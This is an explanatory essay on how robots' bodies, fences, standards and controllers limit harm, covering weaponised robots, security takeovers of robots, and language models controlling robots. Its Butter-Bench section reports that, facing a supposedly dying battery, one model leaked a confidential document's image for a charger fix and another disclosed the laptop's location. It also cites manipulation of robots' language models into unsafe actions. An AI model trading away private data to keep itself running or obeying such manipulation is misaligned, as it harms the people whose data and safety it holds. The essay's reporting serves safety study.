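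The most dependable safeguard is a body that can't do much damage. Suppose a programming error sets a robot vacuum's speed to ten times normal. Its small motors can't reach that speed. The same limit would apply if an intruder took control of the robot.

Weak motors can make a robot safer only if it can still do its task with them. An arm that lifts car doors needs a powerful motor. A humanoid that can do flips has motors far more powerful than it needs to walk slowly across a shop, so its software has to limit their force. If that software fails, the robot could kick someone with the extra power.

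Factories usually keep people away from strong robots. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock switch on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. If the switch cuts the motors' power directly, it works even when the robot's program is wrong. The switch doesn't protect a worker who has bypassed it or is already inside the fence.

This makes it hard to protect workers during maintenance. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and "lockout", which means locking the power switch off so that nobody can turn it back on. At Tesla's factory in Austin, according to Infobae, someone forgot to switch off one of three robots while an engineer was programming nearby. Witnesses said the robot pinned him and dug its metal claws into his back and arm, though the official report listed only a cut to his left hand. Another worker had to press the emergency stop.

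Fences can't protect a person who has to work on the same workpiece as a robot. For this work, ISO 10218:2025, the current international safety standard for industrial robots, allows contact if the force and pressure stay below limits that vary by body part. It distinguishes a brief knock from clamping, where the person can't move away. Engineers test the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece, because a force that is acceptable from a padded surface could be dangerous from a screwdriver.

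These force limits may still work after a software error, depending on where the error is. Typically, sensors measure the force or the motor current, and a safety controller stops the arm when the reading gets too high. If this controller is separate from the software that plans the movements, it can stop the arm even when the planned movement is wrong. If the controller has the wrong limit, or the sensor misses the contact, the arm may go on pushing.

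The standard also doesn't cover some robots that people meet, such as humanoids that greet shoppers. Suresh and colleagues note that robot safety standards focus mainly on manufacturing, and that service industries may need their own.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027, is broader. Manufacturers must assess foreseeable misuse. They must also first try to remove hazards through design, then add guards or other protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference.

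The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that if a machine's behaviour can evolve after it is built, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. This is almost a legal version of the single-purpose argument. An outside body must also assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning before sale. These rules give manufacturers a strong reason to build in limits, but a robot that complies on paper could still act outside its task if only software confines it and an unanticipated error occurs.

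### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

A two-legged robot usually falls over when it loses power, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, while a robot vacuum rolls to a stop. According to Kiến Thức, a two-legged robot that cuts all motor power when it detects a collision may fall on someone, but if it keeps the power on to recover its balance, a faulty controller may keep swinging its limbs.

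A walking robot can release more energy by falling than it carries as it walks. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 200 joules (35 × 9.8 × 0.6), nearly three times the robot's kinetic energy at 2 metres per second. A heavier or taller robot would release more. Brooks advises staying three metres from a full-size walking robot because of this danger.

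Engineers can program a humanoid to crouch or sit down before it switches off, but this requires working sensors, motors and balance software, any of which may already have failed. An overhead tether can catch the robot without any software, though it limits where the robot can go. A barrier can also protect people if it is far enough from the robot. In Shaanxi there was a cordon, but the robot's arm could still reach the boy.

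## How people turn narrow robots to harm by re-equipping them or taking control of them

A robot's body limits the harm it can do only until somebody re-equips it or takes control of it. Re-equipping changes what the robot carries, for example by replacing a tank of pesticide with a bomb. A takeover changes who commands the robot without altering the machine.

### The bomb-disposal robot in Dallas

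On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, killing five and wounding seven. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that officers cornered Johnson in a building, exchanged fire with him and tried for hours to talk him into surrendering. The police chief, David Brown, then told his tactical team to devise a plan that would not put more officers in danger. The team used a bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of the explosive C-4 behind a wall next to Johnson, and the explosion killed him.

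The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. A person steers it remotely using its camera, and its arm can lift 60 to 145 pounds, depending on how far the arm extends. Police usually use such robots to examine crime scenes, assist in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs. Police had already used a few to deliver smoke grenades or tear gas, but experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that US police had never before used a robot to kill someone.

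Only the robot's payload was new. It kept its motors, arm, camera and remote control, and carrying a bomb towards people took the same abilities as its normal work of carrying bombs away from them. The robot's own strength hardly mattered, because a pound of C-4 releases more than two million joules, over ten times the kinetic energy of a car at 50 kilometres an hour.

Atherton argued in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* that the biggest danger was the bomb, not the robot. The bomb did cause the injury, but the robot let police place it beside an armed man without sending an officer. James cites experts who feared that this distance would make police more willing to kill, and others who saw no ethical difference from shooting a gunman with a sniper rifle. Many American police forces had the means to do the same, because the Department of Defense had given them 479 bomb-disposal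 robots between 2006 and 2014.

The case doesn't contradict Jones or Brooks, because the robot decided nothing. But it shows a weakness in the premise that a narrow robot's body can do little beyond its task, since a robot built to carry things can cause any harm its cargo can cause.

### Farm and hobby drones as bombers

In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in the Iraqi city of Mosul dropped grenades on government troops from small hobby drones, which normally carry cameras. Both sides in Ukraine have dropped grenades from such drones since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, and Ukrainian crews have also converted farm drones, which normally carry tanks of pesticide or fertiliser, into heavier bombers.

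In a basic drone conversion, the crew adds a munition and a device to release it. The frame, rotors, camera, navigation and radio link stay the same, and a human pilot still chooses the target. The damage a drone can do depends mostly on how much it can lift. A small camera drone may carry only a grenade, while a spraying drone designed to lift 30 kilograms of liquid can lift the same weight of explosives. Drones can also reach people behind walls and trenches that would stop any ground robot of the same size.

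Manufacturers have had little control over this. DJI, the largest maker of hobby drones, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it didn't want its products used in combat. Soldiers on both sides kept getting its drones from other sellers.

It has become harder to tell how much of the harm comes from converted machines. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in January 2025 than any other weapon, but those casualties include people harmed by drones built specifically for the war. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (September 2026) describes semiautonomous drones in Ukraine that use AI for navigation and targeting. Their makers have changed the controller as well as the payload. Even if most of its parts are sold to hobbyists, a drone that selects its own targets is better evidence about autonomous weapons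 than about civilian machines.

### Rifles on four-legged robots

Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, can walk over rough ground and carry equipment such as cameras. In July 2022, a video showed one firing a weapon. According to Air Force Times (2022), the robot came from Unitree, and Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike manufacturer, had reportedly equipped it.

Soldiers soon did the same. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 so that they could fire it remotely, according to the Reuters reporter Michael Martina. In May 2024, China's state broadcaster published a video of a joint exercise with Cambodia in which Unitree's B1 robots carried assault rifles. The investigative firm Kharon quotes a Chinese soldier in the video as saying the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese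 Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, reports that students, teachers and a military training team at a vocational college in Chongqing fitted Unitree machines with rifles and rocket launchers for an exercise in July 2025. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, says an armed version of a newer Unitree model, the AS2-W, which has wheels on its legs, had appeared in military drills in or near Mongolia a few weeks before the company unveiled the robot.

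The people who armed these robots needed to add a weapon, a mount and a way to fire it remotely, but they could leave the legs, motors and battery unchanged. The balance software was probably useful too, because a robot that can recover from a shove has a good chance of handling a rifle's recoil. The footage doesn't show whether any of the Chinese robots chose their own targets. The Marines' robot didn't have to, because a person fired its launcher.

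A robot dog has a less narrow purpose than a Roomba. Its maker expects customers to attach their own equipment, so part of the work of mounting a rifle is already done. A Roomba is the size of a large dinner plate, so it has little room for a weapon, and an armed one still couldn't climb a step or aim upwards.

Other armed quadrupeds were military from the beginning, so they are weak evidence about narrow civilian robots. A Chinese arms maker showed one, the PF-070, in Riyadh in February 2026. According to Forbes' *Kineski robotski psi naoružani su raketama i mijenjaju budućnost ratovanja* (2026), it carries four guided anti-tank missiles with a range of two to four kilometres, and a person decides when to fire. Global Times' *AI-enabled robotic mastiff unveiled at military expo* (2026) describes another Chinese machine that can carry machine guns.

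Martina reports that an American company, Ghost Robotics, has delivered roughly 1,000 units of its four-legged Vision 60. Most of the buyers are armed forces and government agencies that want the robot for surveillance and search. The US military has also tested one with a rifle turret that uses AI and is meant mainly for shooting at drones, according to Forbes. Although the Vision 60 was already a military robot, adding the turret turned it from a scout into a weapon, much as added payloads did with the civilian robots.

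Armed humanoids are at an earlier stage. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents and found growing interest in humanoids, but no evidence that an operational unit had an armed one.

### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

In October 2022, three months after the Russian video, six robot makers published a promise not to arm their machines. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, told Axios he was concerned about individuals making "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots, and called for policies to prohibit this.

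Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* applies to "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and the software its signatories develop for them. The companies promise not to arm these products or support anyone else who does. They also promise to review customers' intended applications carefully "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

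The letter's signatories say that they don't object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so the letter would probably not have covered the Dallas robot even if its maker had signed. The letter includes no penalty for breaking the promise and no outside checks on whether companies keep it. It also cannot bind a customer who buys a robot and adds a gun later.

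Unitree said in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. Sun thinks this is essentially true. He says Chinese tax incentives, state designations and university purchasing bring civilian robots into military research without anyone having to instruct the manufacturer.

One purchase raises a question about Unitree's promise to review customers. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China said in procurement documents that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Sun cites Kharon's review of the records for this. If Unitree saw those documents and sold the robots anyway, it is hard to see what its review consisted of. But the company may not have seen them, and the pledge's qualifier "when possible" would cover a sale in which Unitree knew nothing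 about the buyer's plans.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out how the Chinese army uses Unitree's robots. Beijing has restricted what people may publish about the military, and an analyst told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew.

None of the armed robots described above came from the other five signatories. Those five may have kept their promise more strictly, but price could also explain the difference. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, and by 2023 the company was selling more than 60 percent of the world's four-legged robots. Anyone who wanted to try mounting a rifle on a robot dog would probably have started with a Unitree.

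The Pentagon later added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, in February 2026 according to Sun and in June according to Martina. The listing limits the American military's future use of Unitree technology but is not a sanction. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Neither measure prevents somebody from arming a robot already in the country.

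### Takeover tests on a factory arm and a surgical robot

The best-documented takeovers are experiments by security researchers. Two of the most detailed are about ten years old, so they show what was possible then, and the specific flaws may no longer exist.

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported that flaws in a modern industrial arm from a major manufacturer let them remotely take complete control of the computers that ran it. Any industrial robot should be able to read its sensors accurately, follow its program, move precisely and avoid hurting people. The researchers described five classes of attack that would undermine these abilities and carried out some of them on the arm.

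A fence with a hardwired gate switch would still protect workers if an intruder took control of the robot's software. But Quarta and colleagues noted that manufacturers were gradually moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, and were also introducing robots that work beside people without a cage. In such a factory, an intruder might also be able to switch off the protection.

They also sent a survey to 50 specialists in industry and universities, and 20 replied. Over half did not think a cyberattack was realistic, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. About 30% had robots that were reachable from the internet. These percentages are very rough because there were so few replies, and specialists interested in security may have been more likely to respond. The researchers separately found 28 industrial robots exposed on the internet but did not try to access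 them.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested the security of the Raven II, a remotely controlled surgical robot used for research. They could control many of its functions and make it ignore the surgeon's commands completely. They could also trigger its emergency stop at will, so a feature that normally protects the patient gave an attacker an easy way to interrupt an operation.

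Twenty engineering students used the robot's graspers to move rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. When the researchers interfered with the students' commands, the arms moved jerkily or late. Three participants finished the task in 40, 33 and 65 seconds under normal conditions, but took 632, 745 and 229 seconds when each command arrived between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds late. Three people are too few for a reliable average, but each took more than three times as long with the delays.

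Bonaci and colleagues were mainly concerned with future remote surgery over public networks, such as in disaster areas or on battlefields, where the last link to the robot might be a drone or a satellite. An attacker has far fewer opportunities when the surgeon sits at a console in the same operating room. The tests therefore don't show that hospital robots of 2015 were easy to take over, and they are even weaker evidence about the robots in hospitals today.

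### Vacuums in homes and a humanoid on a stage

In August 2024, the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke reported flaws that let a stranger near a house take over several home robots made by the Chinese company Ecovacs and use their cameras and microphones.

In October 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities that May. In Minnesota, an intruder shouted racist abuse at the owner's family through the vacuum's speaker. In Los Angeles, a hijacked vacuum chased a dog around the house.

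A Roomba with only the Cruise and Escape behaviours could not have chased the dog, but the person controlling the Ecovacs vacuum could watch through its camera and steer it towards the dog.

The DJI Romo case involved many more machines but apparently no malice. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had wanted to steer his own Romo vacuum with a games controller and discovered that he could access about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people in 24 countries. He could drive them, look and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see floor plans of the homes they cleaned. DJI said it had fixed the problem.

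People in these vacuum cases mostly suffered fright and loss of privacy, neither of which would count as harm under ISO 12100. Both can still matter a great deal to the people affected, and a floor plan or a live camera could help a burglar choose when to break in.

A humanoid can hit harder, and in December 2025 researchers at GEEKcon, a security contest in Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid and made it walk up to a mannequin and knock it over. Press reports also said that the researchers used this robot to take over a second one that had no internet connection. The demonstration was prepared and the target stood still, so it doesn't show how well an intruder could make the robot hit a person who saw it coming.

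Intruders can also target the language models that run some robots. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers, cites experiments in which people manipulated such robots into unsafe actions.

### An intruder gets only what the robot has

In all these cases, the intruder gained the robot's own movements, sensors and location, and any data it had stored. The person who frightened a family in Minnesota could use the vacuum's speaker but could not have made the vacuum pick up a kitchen knife, because it had no arm.

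A robot's location can matter as much as its strength. A weak machine may be in a bedroom, and a surgical instrument may be inside a patient's body. But an intruder who takes over a powerful welding arm can't hurt anyone with it if it stands behind a working fence with nobody inside.

An intruder may be able to make a robot do more than it normally does. If software keeps an arm slow when people are near, someone who controls that software may be able to run the arm at the full speed of its motors. Owners should therefore judge the risk by what the robot's body could do without its software limits. Removing those limits makes little difference for a robot vacuum but could make a large one for a humanoid that can do flips.

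A robot can also be used to harm people who are nowhere near it. Quarta and colleagues point out that an intruder in a factory could introduce tiny defects into its products, and that defects in something like a car can kill people. The victims might be hurt years later and thousands of kilometres from the robot arm.

An intruder can trick people into causing harm by falsifying the information they get from a robot. Bonaci and colleagues describe attacks in which the surgeon's commands reach the robot unaltered, but the surgeon receives false video or touch feedback. The surgeon then makes what looks like the right cut and injures the patient.

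These examples make the limit less comforting, but they don't remove it. A false map from a robot vacuum would at worst leave a carpet dirty, while a false picture in an operating room is dangerous because the surgeon is controlling a blade remotely.

Re-equipping a robot can get around the limits of its design by adding something it didn't have. But this is slow, because it usually requires physical access to each machine. A person with a workshop might arm ten robot dogs in a week, once they had obtained them. An intruder can't add equipment to a robot remotely, but may be able to take control of thousands. The worst combination would be a takeover of robots that already carry weapons, such as an enemy seizing control of an army's drones.

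### One flaw in thousands of identical machines

Every unit of a robot model may have the same security flaw, and an intruder can choose to use it on all of them at once. Ordinary malfunctions, by contrast, usually happen in different machines on different days.

Cars provide the clearest example. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and cut its power on a highway, in a test arranged with the Wired journalist who was driving it. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had a driver and was not a robot, but software controls even more functions in a self-driving car.

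A simple multiplication shows how harm grows with the size of a fleet:

Expected serious injuries = number of machines × share that are active × chance that an active machine seriously injures someone

| Fleet under an intruder's control | Machines | Share active | Chance of a serious injury per active machine | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums, about as many as in the Romo case | 7,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 |
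| Vacuums, as many as the recalled cars | 1,400,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| Humanoids, one year of Unitree's sales | 5,500 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 5.5 |
| Cars, as many as in the 2015 recall | 1,400,000 | 5% | 1 in 100 | 700 |

The number of humanoids comes from Unitree's filings for 2025, cited by Martina, which report sales of slightly more than 5,500. The shares and chances are illustrative guesses. The 1 in 10,000 chance for vacuums is based on the assumptions that they hurt people mostly by tripping them and that most people would notice a vacuum behaving oddly and pick it up.

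With these guesses, someone who controlled every vacuum in the Romo case would probably not seriously injure anyone. With 200 times as many vacuums, the expected number of serious injuries rises to 14. The same number of cars would cause 700, many of them fatal. Even if the guessed chance for vacuums is ten times too low, the cars would still cause five times as many serious injuries.

This gap comes from physical differences between the machines, since the table assumes equal numbers of vacuums and cars, with a smaller share of the cars active. Total harm grows with the number of machines, so the more harm each one can do, the fewer it takes to cause a disaster. The estimate for vacuums would be far too low if an intruder could make their batteries catch fire. None of the takeovers described here involved that, and battery packs normally contain a protective circuit that works independently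 of the robot's main software.

The expected number in the humanoid row is small mainly because there are so few humanoids. If sales reached a million a year and nothing else changed, it would be 1,000. That is more than for the cars because the table assumes that more of the humanoids are active, although each has far less energy than a car. The guess of 1 in 100 is especially uncertain for humanoids because the only one known to have struck a target during a takeover hit a mannequin.

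An expected total also leaves out timing. Fourteen falls over a year would hardly be noticeable among all the other falls in people's homes. Hundreds of crashes within ten minutes could block roads and fill emergency departments, which would make each injury more dangerous than if it had happened alone.

Real fleets are less uniform than assumed in the table. Brooks's figure of 55 million cleaning robots covers many models from many years, and the early ones had no internet connection, so an attacker couldn't take over all of them through a single flaw. Owners also switch machines off, and a company that notices an attack can cut the connection the intruder uses to send commands.

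That connection can also help a manufacturer repair a whole fleet quickly. A vacuum can install an update overnight while it charges. Updating factory robots is harder because an update may stop production or introduce new faults, and Quarta and colleagues warn that attackers can therefore exploit known flaws for longer. They mention a car plant that had 259 robots on a central control and monitoring system.

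## What changes when a general-purpose AI model runs the robot

An owner or an intruder repurposes a robot from outside, whereas a general-purpose AI model changes the controller itself. It therefore tests the premise that a narrow robot's controller holds only the code and computing power its task needs. That was true of the first Roomba, which followed a few rules about bumper switches. It would not be true of a robot vacuum that ran on a vision-language-action model (VLA), even if the robot only ever cleaned floors, because such a model starts out with broad knowledge of pictures and language.

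### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot in a kitchen to pick up the cup. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that turn this instruction into movement.

A visual encoder divides each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that represents what it shows. A large language model, called the language backbone, receives these lists together with the instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints. It combines them, so the word "cup" affects how the model processes the patches that show a cup. An action decoder converts the result into movement commands. Some decoders pick each command from a fixed list, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others start from random numbers and adjust them in several steps until they form a plausible movement, a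 method called flow matching.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-matching model made by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes images from up to four cameras, with up to six recent frames from each, and outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before the model produces a new batch from newer images, so its movements are revised two or three times a second.

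Written as a formula, the controller is a probability distribution:

π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

Here *a* is a short sequence of movements, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors have recently measured, *ℓ* is the instruction, and *θ* is all the parameters. The formula gives the probability of each possible sequence for those measurements and that instruction. Engineers first train the encoder and the backbone on pictures and text from the internet. They then use recordings of robots at work, usually steered by a person, and adjust *θ* to make the recorded movements more probable.

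Nobody writes a rule for cups at any stage. A person can check all four cases covered by the Roomba's two basic rules, but nobody can check the controller's response to every possible image, because a single image at π0.7's resolution consists of about 600,000 numbers. An engineer has to write new code to change a Roomba's task, but the owner of a robot with a VLA can change its task by typing a different sentence.

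### A language model that plans and software that moves the motors

Many robots have two layers, a language model that plans and separate software that moves the motors. If someone asks for a clean kitchen, the planner might output "open the fridge door", and the lower layer would work out the arm movements. The lower layer can be a vision-language-action model (VLA) or an ordinary program for one skill. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) names Figure and Google DeepMind as companies that combine a language model with a VLA. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports that a three-layer system on a humanoid succeeded at 73% of multi-step tasks.

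There are other ways to connect a language model to a robot. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes systems in which the model writes a program that calls the robot's sensing and movement functions, and others in which the model outputs the movements directly as numbers.

The lower layer limits what a planner can make a robot do. A planner that can only choose between driving, turning and docking can still combine these actions for a purpose no engineer had in mind. If the lower layer is a vision-language-action model (VLA), the planner can try any instruction it can put into words.

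### Butter-Bench

In 2014, Brooks wrote that no one was really trying to connect a system like Watson to a Roomba. In 2025, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did something very similar. They put language models in charge of a TurtleBot 4, a wheeled robot built on a base from iRobot, which makes the Roomba. The robot has a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The models could drive, turn, take photos, look at a map, navigate to a point on it, wait, dock, and exchange messages with people.

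The researchers chose such a simple robot to test only the planning. The job was to deliver butter in an office. They tested the whole job and its five parts separately, and each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
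|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Identify the butter bag | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice that the person has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait for pickup | 67% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan a long route | 100% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
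| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

With only five attempts per task, one lucky run changes a score by 20 percentage points. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on the long route to luck, because the robot happened to drift around a corner after several failed attempts. The overall gap between people and models is too large for luck to explain.

The models did worst on the tasks that depended most on people. None of them detected that the recipient had left his desk. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the butter's arrival, before anyone could have taken it. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, scored lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

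The models also made the robot do things its designers hadn't intended. Some steered it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, a model sometimes failed to recognise stairs, or sent the robot closer to photograph them and drove it over the edge.

In another test, the researchers made it appear to the models that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognised the document as confidential. GPT-5 refused to share pictures but told the person where the laptop was. During early development, when the battery really was running out and the dock had failed, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of text about an existential crisis and a robot exorcism, but all the robot did was fail to dock. The researchers couldn't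 reproduce this with newer models.

### Language models in charge of robots in 2026

The models in Butter-Bench are now at least a year old. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests on more capable robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) found that results depended heavily on what the model could control. When language models directly moved a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they could accept, change or replace the movements a VLA proposed.

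On familiar tasks, the VLA still did better alone than with any of these supervisors, which overrode it too often. But Berman and colleagues also created three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, and the strongest language models completed some of them with its help. In these cases, the language models added abilities that the VLA didn't have.

The researchers also let language models steer a real Unitree Go2 robot dog through software that handled its walking. Claude Opus 4.6 walked the dog into a small bin, which caught on its leg, and the dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards a glass door that reflected the table it was supposed to find. No model could take the dog once around the office corridors.

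Slow decisions are a serious problem for robots that have to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while the language models made fewer than one every two seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the models produced their answers, which isn't possible with a real robot that is about to fall.

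In October 2026, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) tested four newer language models, mostly in simulation. GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on following instructions but only 46% on handling objects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best handling score of the four, 47%, while models trained specifically to control robots scored 63% to 66%. These scores give partial credit for completed steps, so the rates of full success may be lower.

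Astra also controlled a real two-armed robot, which picked up cups, stacked blocks and, with depth sensors, folded a towel. But it was slow. In ten simulated tasks, such as picking up a block of a particular colour, it succeeded nine times and took an average of 32.5 minutes per task. A person could walk away from a robot this slow long before it did anything dangerous. Systems in which the model plans the task and faster software controls the movement don't have this limitation.

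### Tasks and homes that weren't in the training data

A controller with broad knowledge may still only be able to repeat the movements it has learned. The best evidence that VLAs can do more than that comes from Physical Intelligence, which has a commercial interest in the result. In April 2025, the company reported that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to it, though not always on the first try. Ai and colleagues tested a later model, π0.7, in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, with sequences of three to six instructions such as tidying items and cleaning up spills. They report a high overall success rate and a large improvement over the earlier models.

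The company also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had collected no folding data on them. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the model succeeded as often as expert human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time. These operators averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots. The news site TokenFeed gives the success rate as 80%, a second-hand figure.

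A third test used an air fryer. The researchers searched the training data and found only two of their own recordings of a robot closing one, plus some data from another laboratory. When they told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into the fryer, it did part of the task after a few false starts. With step-by-step spoken instructions, it did much better. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher who says the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of improving the explanation. The robot's body and the model's parameters presumably stayed the same, so a failed first attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent user could get such a robot to do.

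Tests in simulation give clearer numbers. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a model on sets of tasks it was not trained on. *Zero-WAM* (2026) trains a model partly on videos of people and tests it on seven tasks held out of training. *RoboCasa365* (2026) increases the number of training kitchens from 5 to 2,500 and measures success in ten separate kitchens.

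| Simulated test | New to the model | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, first test | a set of longer tasks | 39.0% | 0.4% before training |
| The same model after further training | tasks and scenes in another simulator | 37.3% | 5.4% before training |
| *Zero-WAM* | seven tasks | 47.0% | 17.5% for a rival model |
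| *RoboCasa365* | ten kitchens | 44.7% | 29.6% with 5 training kitchens |

All four rates are well above their comparisons but below 50%. Real robots add difficulties that a simulator leaves out. *RDT2* (2026) reports that a model trained without any robot data could do basic tasks with unfamiliar robots, rooms, objects and instructions all at once, but that its success rate "is not high". *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) calls the ability to handle unfamiliar situations "the defining bottleneck" for robots outside factories. Its example is a robot that has learned only from one team's data and can't place an unfamiliar kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen.

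A robot that fails at half its new tasks wouldn't necessarily be safe. Its failures would hinder someone who wanted to use it for something complicated and harmful, but a single bad attempt can cause an accident, and a robot that attempts more unfamiliar tasks has more chances to cause one.

### When a shared model is cheaper

Jones expects the simplest, cheapest machine that can do a job to win. Physical Intelligence argues the opposite for its own products, claiming that a ready-made general model significantly lowers "the cost and effort needed to build useful robotic systems". Ai and colleagues provide some support for this, as their single model matched separate specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at some of these tasks. A company that wants a robot for all three jobs might therefore need only one controller.

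A rough calculation shows when each side is likely to be right. Let S be the cost of developing a special controller, A the cost of adapting a shared model to the same job, and e the extra cost per robot of running the shared model, including a better processor or a connection to a remote computer. The shared model is cheaper overall if the number of robots sold, n, is small enough:

n < (S − A) / e

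Suppose a special controller costs $2 million to develop, adapting a shared model costs $200,000, and running the shared model adds $100 to the cost of each robot. The shared model is cheaper for any product that sells fewer than 18,000 units. If the extra cost per robot falls to $10, that limit rises to 180,000. These prices are guesses, but the pattern would hold at other prices. A maker of hospital robots that expects to sell 500 has a strong reason to use a shared model. The reason is weak for vacuums, because the $1.8 million saving, spread over the 55 million cleaning robots that Brooks mentions, comes to about three cents each.

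Jones's argument is therefore strongest for the Roomba and other cheap machines that sell in huge numbers. It doesn't apply to a job like folding assorted laundry if nobody can write a reliable special-purpose program for it at any price.

Special-purpose controllers are still cheaper to run. Huang and colleagues name cost and slow responses as the main barriers to using large language models in robots. Sharrock and colleagues note that robotics companies choose planning models much smaller than the best available, which reduces the delay.

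Robots built for one narrow purpose are still on sale in 2026. In July, Sher's *Test Bench 1.1 Changelog* explained how the review site RTINGS had expanded its mopping tests for robot vacuums to cover scrubbing, smearing and water use separately. Buyers evidently still compare these machines by how well they clean, although the tests can't be used to tell what software the machines run.

Versatile robot bodies are also getting cheap. Ground News' *AI-Powered Vacuum Robots Fail Simple Tasks in New Study* reports that the Chinese company Noetix took advance orders in late 2025 for a child-sized humanoid at about $1,408. If a body like that costs little more than a special-purpose one, a company has less reason to build a separate machine for each job, though a low price doesn't mean the humanoid can do any of those jobs yet.

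### What a vacuum's body still prevents

A robot vacuum run by a general-purpose model would still have no arms and the same motors, so a violent instruction could only make it do what its wheels and brushes allow.

But an owner could tell a vacuum with a camera and a general-purpose model to stay just in front of the feet of the man in the red jumper. The vacuum would be able to do this because, unlike the Roomba that Brooks described, it would have a category for people. If the man tripped over it at the top of the stairs, he could die.

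Training a model only on ordinary chores doesn't confine it to them. In the recordings used to train π0.7, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, and it followed such instructions much better than earlier models had. This makes a robot more useful, but it also means that harmless habits in the training data provide weaker protection against a harmful instruction. A maker can train a model to refuse harmful instructions, though people have already manipulated some robots' language models into unsafe actions.

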